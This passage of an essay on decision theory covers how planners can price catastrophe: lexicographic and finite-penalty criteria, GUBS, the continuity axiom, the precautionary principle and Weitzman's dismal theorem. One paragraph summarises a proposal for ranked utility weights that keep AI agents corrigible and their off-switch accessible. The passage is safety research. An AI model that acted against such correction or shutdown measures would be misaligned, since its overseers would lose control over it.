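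The lower five rewards add up to about 63.3, so a path that avoids a collision and breaks every other rule still beats one that collides and obeys the rest. The reward for avoiding a collision exceeds that sum by about 2.6, which allows a small extra term to separate paths with the same rank. In simulations, the planner produced about seven to ten plans per second. When it approached a stationary car too fast to stop, it changed lanes if the next lane had a gap and otherwise used the shoulder. At a lower speed, it stopped and broke only the rule on minimum speed.

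These weights work because each rule is either satisfied or broken, so the smallest difference on any rule is one whole violation. They can fail when violations are uncertain. Suppose one path has a 1% chance of a collision and crosses a dashed line, while another stays in its lane and has a 5% chance of a collision. The first path gains 0.04 × 66, or about 2.6, for its lower collision risk and loses 16.3 for crossing the line, so the second has the higher expected reward. For the first path to score higher, the weight on collisions would have to exceed 16.3 / 0.04, or about 408. Veer and colleagues assume that the other cars' movements are known in advance, and they leave uncertainty to future work.

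Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes ranked weights for AI agents that accept correction and shutdown. The weights apply to five utility functions, which cover deference to humans, keeping the off-switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, and the gaps between the weights enforce the ranking. Nayebi proves a bound on the probability that the agent violates any of the safety properties when it learns each function with some error and plans slightly below the optimum. The task reward is bounded, which a fixed set of weights generally requires because, as the prospector's cave showed, an unlimited task reward could outweigh any finite penalty.

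## Whether catastrophe should have a finite price

A penalty large enough to make the two criteria agree on one problem may be too small for another. In the factory, a penalty of $10,000 per failed job is above the threshold of $8,000, so both criteria assign the job to the human. Suppose the factory uses the same penalty to choose between two ways of packing the finished parts, one of which adds a one-in-a-million chance of failure per box. The extra risk adds one cent ($10,000 × 0.000001) to the expected penalty, so the finite-penalty criterion selects the riskier way if it saves more than a cent per box. The lexicographic criterion selects the safer way whatever the saving. If the saving were $5 per box, the two criteria would agree only at a penalty above $5 million.

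A planner who faces a known, finite list of problems can use the largest of their thresholds for all of them. Without such a list, the planner has to decide whether failure should get a finite penalty at all, a question for decision theory and ethics.

### Guaranteeing a share of the best goal probability

Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that for every penalty there is a problem in which the policy that succeeds less often has the lower total. Suppose a proper repair costs $10,001 and always works, while a quick fix costs $5 and works once in a thousand times. With a $10,000 penalty for failure, the quick fix totals 5 + 0.999 × 10,000 = $9,995, so the planner chooses it even though it succeeds a thousandth as often. The same construction works for any penalty and any success probability above zero. So no single penalty guarantees even a small fixed share of the best success probability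 in every problem.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) describes such guarantees using a property called α-strong probability-to-goal priority, where α is a number between 0 and 1. A criterion has this property if, in every problem, it ranks a policy π at least as high as π′ only when π's goal probability is at least α times that of π′. Its optimal policy therefore always has a goal probability at least α times the best achievable. The lexicographic criterion has the property with α = 1, while the finite-penalty criterion has it only with α = 0, which provides no guarantee.

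Their example is a person at home at 11 a.m. who has to reach the airport by 11 p.m. The probability of arriving in time is 0.999 for leaving now, 0.998 for leaving in two hours and zero for doing nothing. A lexicographic planner leaves now. If two more hours at home are worth $40, this choice amounts to treating a missed flight as a loss of more than 40 / 0.001 = $40,000. Crispino (2023), in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta*, adds that such a traveller would pay any price for a taxi rather than take a much cheaper bus if the taxi were even slightly more likely to arrive in time.

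With α = 0.998, a criterion can never select doing nothing, but it may select either departure time, because 0.998 / 0.999 is about 0.999, which exceeds α. Of the criteria that Crispino and colleagues discuss, only GUBS and a relaxed version of MCMP can guarantee any chosen α. GUBS combines a utility of cost with a bonus K for success.

Suppose the utility of cost lies between 0 and 1, with 0 for a failed run. A policy with goal probability P is then worth at least K·P, even if its successful runs are extremely expensive. A policy with a lower goal probability P′ is worth at most P′·(K + 1), even if its successful runs cost nothing. The riskier policy can therefore rank higher only if

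P′ / P > K / (K + 1).

So K / (K + 1) is the guaranteed share α. Freire and Delgado compare a policy that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds 89% of the time at a cost of 1. If K is greater than 89, the first policy ranks higher, even if its cost rises to a million. A finite penalty gives no such guarantee because ordinary costs have no upper limit, whereas under GUBS no saving adds more than one unit of utility.

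The guarantee rules out some policies but can leave more than one to choose from. Let the cost C of the airport trip be the number of hours between leaving home and 11 p.m., and let its utility be e^(−0.1C). Leaving now is worth 0.999 × (0.301 + K), and leaving in two hours is worth 0.998 × (0.368 + K), so the traveller leaves now if K is above about 66. To guarantee a share of 0.998, K has to be 499. At that value the traveller leaves now, although the guarantee also allows leaving in two hours.

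Because GUBS limits the utility of cost, it assigns nearly the same utility to all large costs. With the function above, the utilities of costs of 100 and 200 differ by less than 0.00005. In experiments on a river with a strong current, Freire and Delgado found that GUBS with this function had a lower probability of success than a finite penalty at the same cost. A function that fell more slowly gave better results.

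Guaranteeing a share of the success probability also protects only weakly against catastrophe. If the safest policy fails once in a million attempts, a share of α = 0.998 still allows a policy that fails about twice in a thousand, or about 2,000 times as often. A planner can prevent this by choosing α much closer to 1, but no value of K reproduces the lexicographic choice in every problem, because that would require α to be exactly 1.

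### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory rests on axioms, which are conditions that a person's preferences between gambles should satisfy. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version, the person can compare any two gambles, and if they prefer one gamble to a second and the second to a third, they also prefer the first to the third. Under the independence axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion doesn't reverse the person's ranking of them. The continuity axiom requires that if outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

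Let A be a delivery in 4 minutes, B a delivery in 10 minutes and C a fall down the stairs. Continuity requires that, for a small enough probability of falling, the robot's owner would rather gamble on the 4-minute delivery than settle for a certain 10 minutes. If the owner counts a fall as 10,000 minutes, the gamble is better when p satisfies

(1 − p) × 4 + p × 10,000 < 10,

which means p is below about 0.0006. The calculation also works in reverse. An owner who is indifferent between the two at p = 0.0006 has revealed a price of about 10,000 minutes for a fall. If the owner would reject the gamble at every positive p, no finite price fits.

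Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if a theorist drops continuity and keeps the other axioms, each gamble has a list of utility numbers instead of just one, and the person compares the lists lexicographically. Independence still holds. For example, suppose a coin decides whether the robot can choose between the corridor and the landing or has to take the lift. The coin halves the difference in risk between the two plans but doesn't change which is safer.

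Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, writes the rule with two utility functions. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, so its expected value is minus the probability of catastrophe. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits and matters only when policies tie on the first. Both versions of the lexicographic criterion have this form. For the running cost, the second function is minus the ordinary cost of every run. For the conditional cost, it is minus the cost of successful runs and zero for failed ones.

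Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel published a related theory in 1991 that uses an ordered list of sets of probabilities. A person has a main set and one or more further sets, which are used only to break ties. An event with zero probability in the main set can have a positive probability in the next. A remote catastrophe that appears only in the second set can therefore break a tie but can never outweigh an ordinary benefit. Lexical utility has nearly the opposite effect, because it makes the catastrophe outweigh every ordinary benefit.

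An observer can't tell from finitely many choices between finite gambles whether someone rejects the continuity axiom, because a large enough finite penalty would explain the same choices. Someone who turns down $100 to take a one-in-a-million risk of death may put an infinite price on death or a price of $200 million.

### Infinite costs that still allow comparisons

Hyperreal numbers are another way to write the lexicographic order. They include infinite and infinitely small numbers and follow the usual rules of arithmetic. If catastrophe costs H, a positive infinite hyperreal number, then any ordinary difference in failure probability outweighs every ordinary cost, as with the surreal number ω. Ordinary costs decide only between policies with the same failure probability.

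The size of H makes no difference here, since 2H or H/1,000 would produce the same ranking. It matters only if probabilities can also be infinitely small. A risk of 1/H would then have an expected cost of one minute, so a planner could accept it to save two minutes. The planner can therefore assign catastrophe an infinite cost and still accept some risks, but must then say which real hazards have infinitely small probabilities.

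Hyperreal costs also simplify problems with several priorities. When the robot's owner raised the penalty for a fall, the penalty for an injury became too small to keep avoiding injuries the top priority. With a cost of H² for an injury and H for a fall, this can't happen. Even if the owner raises the cost of a fall to 30,000H, the policy with the lower probability of injury still has the lower expected cost, because H² is infinitely larger than 30,000H.

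Similar problems arise in environmental ethics, where some ethicists and economists assign the environment an infinite value to express an absolute duty to protect it. If that value is an ordinary infinity, a large protected habitat has the same value as a small one, and a plan that will probably save a species has the same expected value as one that almost certainly won't. In *The Relatively Infinite Value of the Environment*, Bartha and DesRoches (2017) address these problems by treating the environment as infinitely valuable relative to ordinary goods, while still comparing one environmental outcome with another.

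The same repair gives Pascal's wager a definite conclusion. If salvation is worth H, wagering for God outright is better than tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, because H is more than H/2. Hájek objects that this departs from Pascal, who held that adding one to infinity does not increase it. If salvation is worth H, it could be improved, because H + 1 is greater than H. Likewise for catastrophe, a robot that falls after ten minutes does worse than one that falls after one minute. Planners who use the running cost will accept this, since they already count the time spent before a failure.

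In the repaired wager, the possibility of salvation still outweighs everything else. Someone who thinks wagering is slightly more likely to lead to salvation than not wagering has to wager, however small the probability of salvation and whatever they give up in this life.

### Precaution and strict priority

The precautionary principle calls for measures against a possible harm even when nobody is certain it will occur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where regulators often disregarded the danger of lung disease because they had no scientific proof. By the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible threats.

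The precautionary principle is too vague to settle a particular choice, and critics have argued that no precise version is coherent. Bartha and DesRoches replied in 2021 with the lexical rule. It ranks policies consistently whenever the probabilities and the definition of catastrophe are precise, and they argue that it matches how people reason about precaution in practice.

Their practical argument, as Stefánsson reports it, does not require catastrophe to be infinitely bad. In some high-stakes decisions, nobody knows the probabilities and values well enough to calculate an expected utility. Suppose a chemical has somewhere between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruining a fishery worth between $10 billion and $1 trillion. The expected loss is then between $10,000 and $100 million. If a harmless substitute costs $1 million more, a cost-benefit calculation can support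 either choice. But the regulator can still apply the lexical rule, which requires knowing only that the substitute is safer.

Bartha and DesRoches also argue that people's preferences may be discontinuous within the range of choices they actually face. If no realistic saving would justify the risk to the fishery, a model that rules out every saving gives the right answer in every realistic case. The two criteria agree in the same way when the finite penalty is above the threshold, and the lexical rule then stands in for a penalty too large or too uncertain to write down. This is a good argument for using the rule within a limited set of problems, but it doesn't support using the rule when the substitute costs a trillion dollars.

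Critics also complain that the precautionary principle can't divide resources between several possible catastrophes. Steel and Bartha extend the lexical rule to such cases in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023). If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can happen, the planner minimises the expected number of them. For example, a city that can spend its budget either on a dam that lowers the probability of a deadly flood by 2 percentage points or on a vaccine stockpile that lowers the probability of a deadly epidemic by 1 point builds the dam. If the catastrophes are terminal, meaning that nothing after one makes any difference, the planner minimises the probability that any of them occurs.

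### Small risks that overrule everything else

Two real options almost never have exactly the same probability of catastrophe, so under strict priority ordinary costs and benefits would hardly ever matter. A town deciding between a library and a swimming pool would have to choose the one less likely to start a deadly epidemic, however small the difference.

Freire and Delgado describe a person who has to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can walk up to 9,999 metres upstream and swim, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Each stroke moves the swimmer forward with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves them a metre further downstream. Suppose the river is five strokes wide. A swimmer who starts 5,000 metres upstream goes over the waterfall only if they are carried downstream thousands of times before their fifth successful stroke, which has a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. A lexicographic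 planner walks the other 5,000 metres to the bridge to avoid this risk.

Most people accept small risks of death for convenience, such as by driving to a restaurant instead of eating at home. Economists use such choices to estimate the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small risks of death. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, puts it very roughly at a hundred times a person's yearly consumption. At that rate, someone who consumes $50,000 a year would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for about $5.

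Kolobov and colleagues suppose that climbers on Mount Everest assign an infinite cost to their own deaths. But the climbers could have stayed at home, and if that is safer, giving strict priority to avoiding death rules out the climb. Their decision to go suggests that they accepted some risk of death to reach the summit.

A defender of strict priority can answer that nobody would accept certain death for any amount of money, but this is compatible with continuity if money has limited utility. Suppose staying alive is worth two units and no fortune is worth more than one. No fortune then compensates for certain death, but a gain of 0.0001 units compensates for a one-in-a-million risk. The finite-penalty criterion can't represent these preferences when savings are unlimited, because it gives every dollar equal weight. At a penalty of $5 million, it selects certain death for a saving of $5,000,001.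 The fault lies in valuing money linearly, and GUBS avoids it without giving failure an infinite price.

Another defence is to ignore risks below some level, as most people seem to do. Stefánsson examines this using the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before its first run in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. The laboratory's safety review found no danger, and Stefánsson thinks it was right to go ahead. But nobody could justifiably be certain that the critics were wrong. If the alternative carried no risk of extinction, the lexical rule would have forbidden the experiment whatever its benefits.

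Suppose the rule ignores any risk below one in a billion. The experiment may go ahead if its estimated risk is just below that limit. If one more scientist then sides with the critics and raises the estimate by a trillionth, the estimate may cross the limit, and then no benefit can justify the experiment. Stefánsson objects that such a tiny change should not have such an extreme effect.

Making the limit vague creates a different problem. Suppose a government can choose from a long series of projects, each of which earns a billion dollars more than the one before and adds a trillionth to the risk of extinction. If a trillionth never turns a negligible risk into a serious one, each project is better than the one before. But if the series is long enough, the last project has a clearly serious risk, so the first is better than the last and the preferences form a cycle. The government could instead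 say that neither of two neighbouring projects is permissible when the risk is in the vague range, but if those are its only options, it then has no permissible choice.

The same problem arises for catastrophes that come in degrees. Stefánsson imagines a government that counts an epidemic as a catastrophe once a certain number of patients are in intensive care. The government is about to decide against a lockdown because every expert predicts at least one patient fewer than that. Then an expert whom nobody trusts predicts that the number will be reached. Since this expert might be right, the lexical rule now requires a lockdown, however much harm the lockdown would do.

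A finite price avoids both the jump and the circle, because each trillionth of risk adds the same small amount to the expected cost. Stefánsson concedes that the problem with probabilities won't surprise supporters of the lexical rule, and that the rule may still do better in practice than calculating expected utility from guesses. The objection is most serious for someone who believes that catastrophe is infinitely worse than any ordinary loss, and less serious for a regulator who uses the rule as an approximation and can set it aside when the risk is minute or the cost is enormous.

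### The dismal theorem

An expected loss can be infinite even if every possible outcome has a finite cost. The safe bus with an infinite expected wait was an example, since every passenger eventually got on. Weitzman's dismal theorem applies the idea to climate change.

Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, as a multiple of present consumption. Weitzman uses a standard utility function with a parameter η for aversion to risk. With η = 2, the value Weitzman treats as plausible, utility is −1/C. Utility is therefore −1 at present consumption and −100 after a 99% loss. It is finite at every positive level of consumption but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, is 1/C², which is 1 at present consumption and 10,000 after a 99% loss.

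Weitzman asks how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. Apart from a discount for time, the answer is the expected value of 1/C², where C is future consumption. This is finite if the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with a known spread. But scientists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in the estimate gives the logarithm a Student t-distribution, in which extreme values are more probable than in a normal distribution. The expected value of 1/C² is then infinite, however many observations there are.

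To see why, let y be the logarithm of C. Each time y falls by one, 1/C² grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Far out in the tail, the probability density falls only as a power of the distance. If the power is 20, the density falls by about 18% between y = −100 and y = −101. The product of 1/C² and the density therefore grows without limit, so the average of 1/C² is infinite. More observations raise the power, but far enough out, 1/C² still grows faster than the density falls. With this utility function, expected utility is minus infinity for the same reason.

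An infinite expected loss causes the same ties as an infinite price. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a gamble with an expected utility of minus infinity is worse than a certain loss of 99% of consumption. Continuity therefore fails even though no single outcome has an infinite cost. Continuity holds for gambles with infinitely many outcomes only if utility has a lower limit.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives two, that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero and that very low consumption is probable enough. A simplified model shows how they interact. If the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail, then expected utility is finite when k + 2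 is greater than η, and expected marginal utility is finite when k + 1 is greater than η. Both are finite when η = 2 and k = 2, even though the tail is fat, but both are infinite when η = 3.5 and k = 1.

Nordhaus argues against the first condition using the example of an asteroid. Suppose there is a tiny chance that an asteroid will reduce consumption to zero, and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, society should pay even if the probability were 10 to the power of minus one million. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. This is the same argument as the one against strict priority, and it is persuasive for the same reason.

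Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies to compare. If no policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts are equally bad under every policy and don't affect the choice. To test whether extreme events matter for a decision, a planner can include rarer and rarer ones and check whether the best policy stops changing. For example, a building code might keep houses 100 metres from a fault line because of earthquakes that occur once in a century. If including rarer earthquakes barely changes the distance, the planner can stop. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no best policy. Nordhaus concludes from evidence about past climates and past collapses in consumption that nobody has yet found such a case in climate change, though extreme events can still be very important.

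Weitzman accepts that the expected value is finite if losses are limited, and he limits them with a floor on consumption, which he derives from a price for the survival of civilisation. If the price is 100 times yearly consumption per person, like the value of a statistical life, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. His theorem is that the expected value grows without limit as the price does.

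The disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone can estimate the price well enough to use it than about whether it is finite. At a floor of 1%, a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the floor adds about 10 to the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, and at a floor of 0.1% it adds about 1,000. Nordhaus's asteroid example is a good reason to use a finite price, but it doesn't help in choosing between these two values.
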